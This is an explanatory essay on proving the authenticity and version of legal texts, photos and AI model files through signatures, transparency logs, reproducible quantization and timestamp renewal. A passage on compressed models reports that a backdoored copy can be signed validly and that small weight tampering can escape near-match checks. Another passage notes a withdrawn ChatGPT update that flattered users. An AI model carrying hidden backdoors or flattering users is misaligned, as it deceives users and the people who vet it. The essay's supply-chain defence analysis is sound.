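According to PBS, a programmer named Zvenyach then wrote a script of a couple of hundred lines that checked the Court's website every five minutes and tweeted any edits it found. In October 2015 the Court announced that it would highlight later edits to the opinions on its website and note their dates. Liptak (2015) reported in *Court Plans to Highlight Revisions in Its Opinions* that readers who move the cursor over a highlighted passage see both the old and the new wording. The Court did not credit its critics, but the publicity probably mattered,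 because the practice was more than a century old and changed the year after Lazarus described it.

The announcement also covered web pages that the Court cites. A study had found that about half of 555 links in the Court's opinions no longer worked, and the Court began keeping its own copies of cited pages. Free Government Information's *Supreme Court Website Addresses link-rot and content-drift* uses "content-drift" for the related problem of a page that still exists but has changed since it was cited.

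The reform covered the early versions, and Lazarus told Liptak it was unclear whether the Court would also disclose changes made later in the editing process. In June 2016 the New York Times reported that revisions to opinions from before October 2015 were still hard to detect. The Court now discloses more about the later stages. According to the Supreme Court of the United States' *Table Information*, a note on each revised opinion since the 2021 term lists additional edits, though it describes routine changes to punctuation and formatting only in general terms.

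In early May 2026, the US Supreme Court's *Opinions of the Court* list for the term that began in October 2025 showed 30 opinions. Four had revision dates, including one revised on the day it came out. These notices help only people who go back to the website, because a lawyer who saved the first file has a copy that doesn't show the opinion was revised.

### The Constitution without Sections 9 and 10

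A publisher can also change a text by accident, and readers may then suspect it was deliberate. For part of August 2025, the Library of Congress's Constitution Annotated website was missing a large part of Article I, including the guarantee of habeas corpus, the right of people in custody to challenge their detention in court. The site had almost 15 million visitors in fiscal year 2025.

The Library of Congress Office of Inspector General's *Management Advisory Memorandum* (2026) traces the fault to a routine update on August 4, when a staff member added notes on recent Supreme Court decisions. One link lacked a required tag, and the software stopped processing the article there, so the rest of Section 8 and all of Sections 9 and 10 disappeared from the page. Members of the public reported the gap on August 5, and technicians uploaded a corrected file that afternoon. On August 6, staff twice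 overwrote it with the earlier, faulty file, at 10:57 a.m. and 12:06 p.m. The full text was back by 4:45 p.m.

The inspector general found no sign of wrongdoing or outside influence. But the White House had said in May that it was considering suspending habeas corpus, and *Yes, sections of the Constitution were missing on a government website* (Putterman, 2025) quotes a Threads post accusing the government of having "quietly removed" the sections. No law had changed, since only a formal amendment can alter the Constitution.

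People tested the accusation with the Internet Archive, which saves dated copies of web pages. Putterman reports that they found the full text in a copy from July 17 and the gap in later copies. The inspector general puts the start of the fault more than two weeks after July 17. Both accounts can be right if the Archive saved no copy between July 17 and August 4. Its copies can only show that the text disappeared between two visits. A public record of every version would have shown when the first fault and both overwrites happened.

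Signing would not have prevented the accident. Software that signs whatever a website publishes would have signed the shortened Article I too. The overwrites are even harder to catch, because the faulty file was a real earlier version and any signature on it would still have been valid. Security engineers call this a rollback. To prevent one, the publishing software has to track which version is newest and reject older ones. The Library kept its files in git, which records successive versions, but that did not stop anyone from replacing a current file with an old one.

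### Keeping the old text and announcing the new one

UELMA's "baseline" copies deal with part of this problem. In its commentary, the Uniform Law Commission adds that when a publisher changes a record, the changed version is a new record that needs its own backup, because the outcome of a current lawsuit may depend on an earlier version of a statute. Under this approach, the act on appeals would have one baseline with "may" and another with "shall", and a copy of either version should match its own baseline.

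This works if readers know which baseline to use. UELMA does not require the publisher to mark a version as out of date or to announce a correction. A publisher that overwrote the first baseline would breach its duty to preserve the text, but readers who checked new copies against the new baseline would see nothing wrong.

The EU's 2024 regulation on the Official Journal requires a change to be announced in at least one situation. The Journal is supposed to be unalterable, but data protection law or a Court of Justice ruling can oblige the Publications Office to remove something, such as a person's name. The Council of the European Union resolved this conflict by requiring a new version, published with a notice that information has been removed. The Publications Office must keep the original in its archives indefinitely and may disclose it only as EU law allows.

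The US Supreme Court's notices show both the old wording and the new, while the EU's notice records only that a change took place. The difference makes sense, because printing the removed name in the notice would make it public again. But readers have to trust that the Publications Office removed only what the law required, and anyone who wants to check has to apply for access to the archive.

### How a transparency log works

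A transparency log is a public list of signed items to which the operator can add entries, built so that outsiders can detect any later change or deletion. It uses the same pairwise hashing that lets a video player check one piece of a file. For a law publisher, it would work like this:

1. The publisher signs a version of an act and sends the log the act's name, the file's hash and the signature.
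2. The log's operator adds the entry at the end of the list.
3. The operator combines the entries' hashes in pairs until one value, called the root, remains, and signs it together with the time and the number of entries.
4. The reader's software requests the few hashes that connect the reader's file to the root and recalculates the root. If the result matches, the file is in the log.
5. Outsiders called monitors read the new entries and look for ones that should not be there. Others, called witnesses, check that each new root extends the previous one and that everybody is seeing the same root.

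The toy digest from the first section can show why this works. We combine two digests by doubling the first, adding the second, and taking the remainder after division by 33. Suppose the log has four entries: the act with "may" (digest 4), two unrelated documents (12 and 7), and the amended act with "shall" (17). The first pair gives 2 × 4 + 12 = 20, and the second gives 2 × 7 + 17 = 31. Combining those gives 2 × 20 + 31 = 71, whose remainder, 5, is the root.

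A reader who has the "may" version, whose number is 4, needs only two numbers from the log, 12 and 31, to compute the root, 5. If the operator secretly replaces the first entry with the "shall" text, to make it look as if the act had always said "shall", the first pair's number becomes 13 and the root becomes 24. Anyone who kept the old root can then see that someone has changed an earlier entry.

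If the log grows by four more entries that combine to 19, the new root is 2 × 5 + 19 = 29. A witness who saved the old root, 5, needs only the 19 to confirm that the first four entries haven't changed. With a real hash function, the operator can't feasibly find a false history that gives the same root.

With a log, the lawyer's software can look up the act by name, find the later entry and warn that the "may" version is out of date. A publisher also can't secretly give two readers different texts, because it would have to log both or leave one reader with a file that fails the check. Anyone who steals the publisher's key has to log a forgery publicly to make it pass. Chrome and Safari now reject newly issued public website certificates that are not in public logs, so Google could find a false certificate like DigiNotar's by searching the logs for its own name.

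These benefits depend on software that requires a log entry and on a publisher that has promised to log every version. Somebody also has to read the log. Lazarus, and later a script, filled that role for Supreme Court opinions. Among the law publishers described so far, Utah comes closest to keeping a log with its dated sets of hashes, but the legislature could change an old set undetected unless an outsider had saved a copy.

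A permanent log can also reveal information that the law requires a publisher to remove. Even if the log holds only the act's hash, when a single name is missing from the public version, anyone can try names in the gap until the hash of the result matches the logged one. A publisher could prevent this by adding a long random number to every file before hashing it. Nobody without the original file could then check guesses against the log, which would still show that an earlier version had existed.

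### Signing a list of model files

AI developers also replace files under the same name, and a released model has many files. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a format for signing them all together. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the software in April, and *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the format in June.

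The signing program hashes every file in the release, including the weights (the numerical parameters that training produces), the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into units the model can process. It then lists each file's path with its hash, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Finally, it signs the list and stores the signature in a separate file, so the model stays unchanged.

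The developer can sign with a certificate, with a bare key, or through Sigstore, a free service that spares the developer from guarding a key for years. The developer logs in to Sigstore with an ordinary account, such as a work email, and Sigstore issues a certificate for that account that lasts only minutes. The program then signs with a temporary key, and a public transparency log called Rekor records the signature. The log entry shows that the signature was made while the certificate was valid.

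To check a model, the user runs a short command that names the folder, the signature file, the account that should have signed, and the login service that verifies the account. The program verifies the signature, hashes the files again and compares the results with the signed list.

The user has to know in advance which account should have signed the model, because an impostor can sign a false model from an account with a similar name. Simon Josefsson (2026), a software developer, complained on a security mailing list that the newer signing tools have given up on the problem of distributing public keys. He was less worried about Sigstore's reliance on one central log, because monitors and witnesses watch it. Model hubs could reduce the risk of impostors by showing the expected account on each developer's page.

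The format's other weak point is versions. If a developer fixes a security flaw and publishes new files under the old name, a download site that still has the old files can serve them with their original signature, and the check will pass, as it would have for the Library's faulty file. A Rekor entry at least gives the user a date, but a developer that signs with its own certificate does not have to use a log. In June 2025 the working group still planned to add the model's version number, among other details, to the format. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) likewise presents signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

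### Compressed and fine-tuned copies

Many people who run a model on their own computer use a compressed copy, which stores each weight in about four bits instead of sixteen. Someone other than the developer usually makes this copy, and the developer's signature doesn't cover it.

Whoever made the compressed copy could sign it, but that would show only who made it. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that someone who hides a backdoor in a compressed model can sign the result as validly as an honest person can. An outsider can show that a copy is faithful only by compressing the signed original again and getting exactly the same file.

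That is harder than it sounds, because the compression program has to choose a scale for each small block of weights. It divides the weights by the scale and rounds the results to whole numbers. Suppose one computer chooses a scale of 0.100 and another chooses 0.101. A weight of 1.06 becomes 11 on the first computer, since 1.06 ÷ 0.100 is 10.6, and 10 on the second, since 1.06 ÷ 0.101 is about 10.495. Both are reasonable approximations, but the files differ and so do their hashes. Real differences in scale are much smaller, and come from how a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, handles arithmetic.

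Liu and Tsai examined the most downloaded compressed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2026. They looked at 198 collections of files in GGUF, a common format for running models locally. For 148 of these, an outsider could obtain the inputs needed to repeat the compression. None recorded the computing environment that had produced the files, so an outsider could not reproduce any of the 198 from recorded information alone.

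The zero partly reflects the file format, which has no field for the environment, and doesn't mean the files can't be reproduced. Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce files from four collections that disclosed their other inputs. Using only the published descriptions, they reproduced none of the files of the most common type. After they supplied two missing details, the compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for compressing each part, they reproduced seven of eight files exactly on ordinary PC processors and five of eight on ARM processors.

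Accepting a near match would leave room for tampering. In the tests, ordinary differences between computers could hide random changes to about 0.2 percent of the weights, and the statistical check missed a targeted change entirely. The problem seems easy to fix. One compiler setting, which is not the default, made every tested platform produce the same file and worsened the model's predictions of text by only 0.06 percent on a standard measure. Programmers have already worked on making builds of ordinary software reproducible, and independent rebuilds now match more than 96 percent of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of Linux.

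The EU's consolidated texts are also convenient versions made from signed originals. A reader can compare one with the official acts sentence by sentence, but nobody can compare billions of compressed weights with their originals that way.

Fine-tuning, which means training a released model further on new data, also changes the weights and breaks the signature. An outsider would need the new data and every training setting to repeat it. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that of 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face, 29.6 percent were labeled with the model they came from and 7.1 percent with their training data. Some of the models without a listed parent are original models. The parent label is also only the uploader's statement, and a signature on the parent model does not confirm it.

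### Who signs models

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model of its own in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. This is the best example of complete signing, so a missing signature on one of those models is a real warning. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that the format is also built into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. Google (2025) planned to build signing into the process of uploading a model to a hub, so that developers would hardly notice it.

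All of this comes from the organisations that created the format. Google and NVIDIA employees wrote the specification with HiddenLayer, a security company. Building a tool into a hub does not show how many uploaders use it. In October 2026, Liu and Tsai described the field as still adopting signing, citing Sigstore's tool and NVIDIA's catalogue as examples. They did not count signatures, so their figure of zero is for reproducibility, not signing.

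The pattern fits the earlier prediction that voluntary signing would spread first among model files that businesses install. Hobbyists who download a compressed model have no security department to insist on a signature, and the person who compressed it often works for free. Hubs are best placed to change this because they could sign or log every upload by default, without waiting for each developer to act.

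### Models without a file

Users of a hosted model, such as the one behind a chatbot, have no file to check because the weights stay on the company's computers. The company can replace the model at any time without changing its name. OpenAI kept the same model name when it updated the model behind ChatGPT in April 2025, and when it withdrew the update within days after users complained that it flattered them.

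The weights are only part of what can change. The company may compress the model to save money, rewrite the instructions the model receives before each conversation, add a filter, or send easy questions to a smaller model. Any of these can alter the answers, and a customer who sees a difference can't tell which one caused it.

AI providers usually identify model versions by name. Some offer business customers a dated name for a particular version and a general name that always leads to the latest one. The dated name works like a citation to a statute as it stood on a given day, and the general name works like a link to the current code. A company that has tested its product against the dated version can move to the next one when it is ready. But customers have to trust the provider to keep the model behind the dated name unchanged. They also have to trust its release notes and advance warnings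 of withdrawal.

Customers can test for changes, though much less precisely than Lazarus could compare two opinions. Suppose a company asks a model the same 200 questions each month, and the share of correct answers falls from 90 to 84 percent. Answers vary by chance, and the uncertainty in the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.84 \times 0.16}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

The drop of 0.06 is about 1.8 times that uncertainty, and an unchanged model would show a gap at least that large about 7 percent of the time. With 1,000 questions, the same drop would be four times the uncertainty and would almost never happen by chance, but the company would still know only that something had changed.

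The Court's record suggests that publishers disclose quiet changes once outsiders can easily prove them. Changes to hosted models are harder to prove, so their providers should face less pressure than the Court did. But business customers can move their spending to another provider, so dated versions should be more common in products for businesses than in consumer chatbots.

A provider could give stronger evidence of which model version it used without releasing the model. It could publish a hash of the weights in a transparency log and attach the same hash to each signed answer. Customers would see when the hash changed, and a false hash could later be used against the provider, which would have signed it. Some processors also have trusted execution environments, which Liu and Tsai describe as hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Customers would then not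 have to take the provider's word for it. The statement would need to cover the standing instructions and filters as well as the weights. The provider could hash those too and keep them private. Customers would learn when each one changed but not how, much like readers of an Official Journal from which the Publications Office has removed a name.

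## Keeping proof valid for decades

In 2060 a lawyer may need the act on appeals as it stood in 2027, because the ownership of a house depends on an appeal lost that year. Even if the lawyer's copy matches the signed file exactly, it may fail the signature check, because the check relies on certificates, companies, software and cryptographic algorithms that may have changed in those 33 years.

### Why signatures age

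Certificates usually expire within a few years, which limits how long the holder has to guard the secret key. *Policy requirements for time-stamping authorities*, a 2002 document from the European standards body ETSI, notes that certificate authorities may stop handling information about revoked certificates once those certificates expire. Someone who opens the act in 2060 then can't find out whether the authority had revoked the certificate before the signing, and so can't rule out that a thief signed the act with a stolen key.

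A timestamp can keep a signature valid after its certificate expires by showing that the signature was made while the certificate was still valid. Sigstore, the free signing service that some AI developers use, requires in its timestamping policy (Debian's *tsa-policy.md*) that the timestamp date from before the certificate expired and before any revocation.

But a timestamp is also a signature, and the timestamping service's own certificate expires. According to AOC Consortium's *Renewal of certificates used to sign time stamps*, this public service in Catalonia replaces its certificate every year so that each stamp lasts at least three years. Its early stamps could expire much sooner. The certificate from 2006 expired on March 31, 2010, and the service installed the next one on October 15, 2009. If the service used the old one until then, a stamp from the last week was valid for less than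 six months.

Companies also close or lose their place on trust lists, as DigiNotar did, and algorithms weaken as computers get faster and mathematicians find better attacks. In the toy example from the first section, anyone who can factor 33 can sign "The court shall extend time" as well as the publisher can. If real keys became that weak, a library in 2060 might hold both the "may" and the "shall" file, each dated 2027 with a signature that passes. The lawyer could not work out from the two files alone which one is the forgery.

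Hash functions also weaken. The toy hash gives "The court may extend time" and "The time may extend court" the same digest. If a real hash function became that weak, a forger could attach a genuine signature and its genuine timestamp to a false text.

### How the Official Journal's seals stay valid

The remedy is to get fresh evidence about an old signature while it still passes the check. *Health informatics*, a standard for signed medical records, lists the stages as a basic signature, a trusted timestamp, a bundle of validation data and then archive timestamps. The Publications Office of the EU goes through much the same stages for the Official Journal. The fourth version of its signature policy, in force since October 1, 2023, is available in Portuguese as EUR-Lex's *Política de assinatura do Jornal Oficial* (2023). After the sealing and timestamping described earlier, it sets out these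 steps:

1. The office publishes the timestamped seal on EUR-Lex and keeps an identical copy.
2. It waits 24 hours, which gives the certificate authority time to publish a revocation that somebody reported just before the sealing.
3. Its software turns the seal into a "self-sustaining" form with a further timestamp. In this form the seal carries the validation data, so a later checker doesn't have to ask the certificate authority for it.
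4. The office replaces the first seal on EUR-Lex with the longer-lasting one.
5. It sends copies of the PDFs and the seal to its long-term preservation system.
6. When necessary, it adds another archive timestamp to extend the seal's validity.

Suppose the act on appeals has a timestamp from 2027 whose certificate runs until 2031. In 2030 the office gets a second timestamp, valid until 2034, that covers the PDF, the seal and the first timestamp. It gets a third before 2034, and so on. In 2060 a checker starts from the newest timestamp, which is still valid, and uses it to confirm that the previous one existed before its certificate expired. The checker repeats this step back to 2027. If each timestamp lasted only the three years that the Catalan service guarantees, a record would need at least sixteen renewals to last fifty years. A timestamp added after the previous one expires leaves a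 gap, because it shows only that the older ones existed by the later date.

Each renewal also has to rehash the PDF with a hash function that is still strong. In the toy example, a new timestamp on the old digest, 4, would match both "The court may extend time" and "The time may extend court".

The policy requires the office to preserve the signed issues and keep their signatures valid indefinitely. It sets no timetable for renewing the signatures, and it allows a secure archive instead if the protection is at least as good. So even an office with a thorough signing procedure may come to rely on custody.

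Someone checking a 2027 issue in 2060 will also need to know who had authority to sign it. The office therefore has to publish the certificates of its past signers with the dates of their authority. It must not publish this list in the Journal itself, because readers would have to trust the list before they could verify the Journal that contains it. The signature policy also changes. EUR-Lex's *Authentic Official Journal Signature Policy* (2013) is the second version, which took effect on July 1, 2013, the day the electronic edition became the authentic one. Each version governs the issues of its own period, so somebody has to keep the old versions too.

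The scheme's weak spot is the emergency procedure. If the signing software fails unexpectedly, the office may sign each PDF directly without a timestamp. Anyone checking those PDFs later would have less evidence of when the office signed them, unless it added a timestamp soon afterwards.

A signature kept in a separate file is the better design for a text that has to last. The EU's seal works this way, so the office can replace it without changing the PDF. A reader who saved an act on the day of publication can fetch the newest seal years later and check the old PDF with it. GPO's signatures are inside its PDFs. If GPO renewed one, the file and its hash would change, and the copies that libraries already hold would keep the old signature.

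Renewal also works only if different programs can read each other's layers of timestamps. *Report of 2023 LTA Signature Plugtests* (Rizzo, Cruellas and Velez, 2024) covers a remote event that ETSI organised to test LTA signatures.

### When the archive has to change the file

All of this works only if the file never changes. The Official Journal uses PDF/A, a form of PDF designed for archiving, which postpones the need to convert files. But if ordinary programs can no longer open PDF/A by 2060, someone will have to convert the act to a new format. Conversion will break its seal, and the timestamps will not protect the new file, so the archivists' objection to relying on signatures will apply here too.

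The archivists' alternative is to use the archive's own records as proof. Before converting the act, the archivist checks the seal on the old file one last time. The archivist then records the result, the date, the conversion program, and the hashes of both files. The archive protects that record from changes. The lawyer in 2060 relies on it just as someone looking at a cropped photograph relies on the editing program's statement that the camera's record passed its check.

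The archive can also keep the old PDF. An expert with old software could then repeat the check, and the lawyer would have to trust the archivist only on whether the new file has the same words as the old one. Text is cheap to store, so an archive has little reason to discard the signed original. Paper and microfilm avoid the problem. The Texas State Library and Archives Commission recommended keeping the state's session laws in print and on microfilm or another approved format, in addition to the digital copies.

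GPO already does much of this. Its *Digital Preservation* lists active monitoring of file formats, weekly backups, at least two archival copies in separate locations, and "fixity checking" (confirming that stored files have not changed). Each archival package includes metadata in PREMIS, a standard for recording what an archive has done to a file. GPO replaced its ten-year-old preservation policy on July 1, 2026.

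If the proof is in the archive's records, readers need a reason to trust the archive, and outside certification is meant to give them one. The international standard ISO 16363 has 109 criteria, covering staffing, finances, preservation planning, security and backups. GPO passed in December 2018, the first organisation in the United States and the second in the world to do so, and it goes through recertification every year. In December 2023 it added CoreTrustSeal, a certification whose participants review other applicants.

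Certification makes it more likely that an archive will do its job, but it doesn't authenticate any particular document. GovInfo held about 2.5 million publications in early 2024, and GPO was adding about 3,000 a week, so no auditor could examine them all. DigiNotar failed despite regular audits. ISO 16363 certification is also rare. GPO's *GovInfo Earns New Certification For Digital Trustworthiness* (2024) describes GPO as the only holder in the world, and a certificate with one holder can't help readers choose between archives. Its rarity fits a complaint reported by Norsk Regnesentral that certification costs too much for most small repositories.

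Financial sustainability is one of the standard's headings, and the history of Data Seal is a good argument for including it. Data Seal was a free program for authenticating legal texts. Users could check a file by dragging it into a window. U.S. Open Data, the organisation that made it, was funded by the Shuttleworth, Knight and Alfred P. Sloan foundations and had always planned to be temporary. In June 2016 it announced that it was closing. Four years later the Texas committee found that anyone could still download the code and that a company, Silicon Valley Software Group, offered to host it for a fee. A state could therefore still have used the program, but without the original maintainers it would have had to maintain the code itself or pay the company.

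### Photographs and model files

Content Credentials follow the first stages of the EU's procedure, but a photo taken offline may have no timestamp. Once the certificate expires, a checker has no independent evidence that the photo was signed before then. Soon after the photo is taken, a newspaper can reduce this problem by opening the file in a program that checks the camera's record and writes a new one with its own timestamp.

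Later renewals are harder to arrange. The Publications Office has a legal duty to look after one journal, but a photographer has to renew the timestamps or find an archive that will. People also know in advance that a statute will matter, whereas a photograph of a flooded city hall may become important only thirty years later, in a lawsuit over drainage, when nobody has renewed its timestamps.

*Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), written by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises organisations to decide early how long their proof must last. An event announcement needs proof only until the event. People may want to verify recorded testimony more than 25 years later, and the guidance warns that its certificates and timestamps may not last that long. Certificate providers and hosting services may close, and the means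 of checking the proof must also survive. Because most organisations eventually shut down, the guidance suggests spreading the content and records across many holders, but it calls such systems immature and expensive.

That seems too pessimistic about storage, which the LOCKSS libraries have managed cheaply for years. The guidance is more persuasive about the checking software, since no public service for checking photographs has yet run for anywhere near 25 years.

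Sigstore's certificates last only minutes, so signed model files depend almost immediately on dated evidence, usually a log entry. A developer can renew this evidence more easily than a photographer can, because the developer still has the model and its list of hashes and can sign the list again with a newer algorithm. Most models go out of use within a few years, but a dispute over a loan or a diagnosis can outlast the model that contributed to the decision. A regulator might then need proof of exactly which files a bank or hospital had installed.

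### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

Renewal schedules normally follow the expiry dates of certificates, but an algorithm can fail at any time. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing AI models that they had not released. In the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published, the companies describe the weaknesses as mathematical, which means that a software patch to one product will not remove them. They name no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards institute NIST. (Post-quantum cryptography is designed to withstand future quantum computers, and it relies on different mathematics.)

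The US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US agencies had already said on December 2 that the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", and the NSA urged operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum methods faster. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that new equipment for those systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, and that an executive order earlier in the year moved the federal deadline for completing the switch from 2035 to 2030.

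The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that he expected the threat to remain a matter for national security and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. Britain kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems, and Whitehouse said such dates "aren't optional". Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, read the joint statement as a strong sign that no cryptographic apocalypse is imminent. The companies are nonetheless moving their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

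It would be a mistake to plan for only one switch to post-quantum signatures. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme not yet in use. On November 30, Anthropic published separate results on module lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards, including the signature standard ML-DSA. Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the new attack would need a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best attacks already known. The standards therefore stand, and Ryan (2026) agrees in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*. But the group expects the attack to improve soon, and Anthropic told users that it was "somewhat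 less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

The group recommends combining schemes based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one scheme can be replaced quickly. For example, an archive could timestamp each record twice, using unrelated algorithms, so that a forger would have to break both.

### What the switch means for old signatures

Signing new documents with a stronger algorithm does not protect old ones. The owner of an old signed record can protect it by getting a timestamp made with a sound algorithm before anyone can forge the original signature. Encrypted messages are harder to protect after the fact. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting them, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*. If adversaries can decrypt those messages in ten years, the senders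 can do nothing about it now.

The table assumes that forgers have learned to imitate signatures made with an old algorithm, but that the hash function is still sound.

| What comes with the record | What a reader can still establish |
|---|---|
| The old signature only | Nothing, since a forger could have made it |
| The old signature and a timestamp made with the same algorithm | Nothing, since a forger could have made both |
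| The old signature and a timestamp that a sound algorithm produced before the forgeries began | The signed file existed when its signature was still hard to forge |
| An entry in a public log that outsiders copied before the forgeries began | This exact file existed by the date of the copy |
| Copies that independent libraries collected earlier | Whether the wording matches theirs |

Renewing the proofs need not take much work. An archive can repeatedly combine the hashes of all its files in pairs, as a transparency log does, until one value remains, and get a timestamp for that value. For GovInfo's 2.5 million publications, the proof for any single file would need about 22 additional hashes. The online repositories that hold copies of Content Credentials could do the same for millions of pictures at once, and someone whose copy of a picture has an old signature could look up the renewed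 proof there.

Archives can't tell which of their records are most urgent, because the companies and governments have named no algorithms. The secrecy is reasonable, since naming them would help attackers, but it makes it prudent to timestamp everything that relies on cryptography due for replacement. A new timestamp can't show that a record was genuine before it was stamped. The weaknesses have always existed, so somebody could in principle have found them earlier and forged a record, and a new timestamp on it would be just as valid as on a genuine one. The confirmations on Estonian signatures had the same limit. Nobody has reported such a forgery, and copies collected years ago are the best protection against one.

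Cameras will be harder to update than archives. The NSA told organisations to identify equipment they cannot patch, and warned that some products on sale today may be impossible to secure later. A camera that keeps its signing key in a chip will be one of these if the chip can't run the new algorithms. GPO can replace one signing system in its own offices, but C2PA would have to choose a date after which checkers reject old-algorithm signatures unless a timestamp shows they were made before it. Checkers would then reject genuine pictures taken with older cameras after that date.

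## What makes publishers sign: duties, costs and incentives

Signing a file costs its publisher some money at the start, and keeping the proof usable costs more every year. Most of the benefit goes to other people, such as a reader who later has to show that a copy is genuine.

Authentication often costs a state publisher little, judging by the estimates for UELMA that the American Association of Law Libraries collected, but the benefit goes to litigants and courts, not to the office that pays.

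An AI developer's incentive to sign depends on what it is signing. The business customer who pays for a model file also checks the signature, so the developer can recover the cost of signing. With a generated picture, the customer pays, but the mark helps strangers who see the picture later. Some customers, such as an advertiser who wants the picture to pass for a photograph, would rather have no mark. A developer that marks its output may lose those customers to one that doesn't, so each developer has a reason to wait for the others to go first.

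A camera maker pays for secure chips, certificates and C2PA's conformance process, and risks embarrassment like Nikon's. News agencies may pay extra for signed pictures, but most people who buy a phone never have to prove that a photograph is real. The market looks much as one would expect. Katz (2026), in *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label. Cameras Are Next*, reports that Leica, Sony, Canon and Google sell devices that sign, while Apple has not committed to Content Credentials. (Katz works for Encypher, a company that sells provenance technology.)

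A platform has to preserve the signed records, read them and display the result. This benefits its viewers, but a label may make a popular post less appealing. If the platform discards a record, the money others spent on producing it doesn't help anyone who receives the content afterwards.

In all of these cases except the model files, the people who bear the burden get little of the benefit. That would explain why voluntary schemes stall until a rule or a default removes the choice. Software is a better test of this claim than law, because thousands of independent publishers have faced different rules for the same task.

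### Signing in four package registries

Programmers download ready-made software components, called packages, from online registries, and publishers can sign the packages they upload. Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues (2024), in *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries*, measured signatures on about 476,000 packages that had at least five versions between 2015 and 2023. The packages came from Maven Central for the Java language, PyPI for Python, Docker Hub for containers (programs bundled with everything they need to run) and Hugging Face for AI models. The last column of the table is the product of the two before it.

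| Registry | Policy | Items signed in 2023 | Signatures that passed the check | Items with a valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Mandatory since 2005 | 97.1% | 72.9% | 71% |
| Docker Hub | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% | 1% |
| PyPI | Optional until May 2023, then withdrawn | 0.2% | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Hugging Face | None | 0.1% | 23.9% | 0.01% |

Maven Central and PyPI used the same signature system, PGP, so the technology can't explain the difference in signing between them. Changes within registries also suggest that other factors affect signing. In March 2018 PyPI removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing, and the signing rate fell. In September 2019 Docker Hub began to show more information about where images came from, and signing there rose early the next year, though it stayed rare.

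News of security breaches had no visible effect on how often publishers signed. In December 2020, the public learned that attackers had hidden malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds, one of the largest attacks of its kind. Neither the attack nor the US government's response changed signing rates in any of the registries. Even the 2019 break-in at Docker Hub, which forced more than 100,000 users to secure their accounts, didn't lead Docker Hub's own publishers to sign more.

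Requiring signatures did much less for their quality. More than a quarter of Maven Central's signatures failed, nearly always because of a problem with the public key. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, since the researchers counted a signature as failed if its key had expired by the time they checked, even if the key was valid when the publisher signed. But about a sixth of the signatures with expired keys were made after the expiry, so they were never valid. Probably few people were checking signatures, since failures on this scale would have stopped most programmers' work if their tools had required valid ones.

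Docker Hub has a perfect score because its tool creates the signature and won't upload a faulty one. For the same reason, the researchers could only see whether a signature existed. No registry in the study combined a mandate with a dedicated tool, but Schorlemmer and colleagues predict that doing both would produce many high-quality signatures.

They also found that an item was much more likely to be signed if an earlier version of the same package had been. On Docker Hub, the probability was 2.5 percent overall but 88 percent for these items, and on Hugging Face it rose from 0.07 to 15 percent. They interpret this as the effect of the one-time effort needed to start signing. Part of the difference must be self-selection, because people who sign once are the ones who care about signing, so a default that signs for everybody would not necessarily keep 88 percent of them signing.

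The registries have since moved towards signing by default. In November 2024 PyPI reintroduced signing in a new form based on Sigstore, and the standard tool for publishing to PyPI from GitHub now signs automatically. Docker announced in 2025 that it was retiring the little-used tool behind the perfect score.

Only one of the four registries had a mandate, and Java may simply attract more companies with security departments. Still, the size of the gap and the changes at PyPI and Docker Hub make the claim convincing for large groups of independent publishers. It is too strong for a single company whose customers check signatures, since NVIDIA signs all its own models in its catalogue though no law requires it.

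### The EU's marking duty

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, makes marking AI output compulsory for most companies that offer generative AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) distinguish providers, who offer an AI system under their own name, from deployers, the organisations and professionals that use it. Providers must mark the system's images, audio, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI output. Deployers must tell people when they show them a deepfake, and must disclose AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

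Foreign companies have the same duties if people use their output in the EU, unless the companies couldn't foresee that use. The guidelines exempt source code, spelling corrections and minor cropping. A chatbot that summarises the act on appeals has to mark its summary, but one that only reproduces the act does not. Translations are exempt too, although a translation can turn "may" into "shall" as easily as a summary can. The guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice could draw these lines differently.

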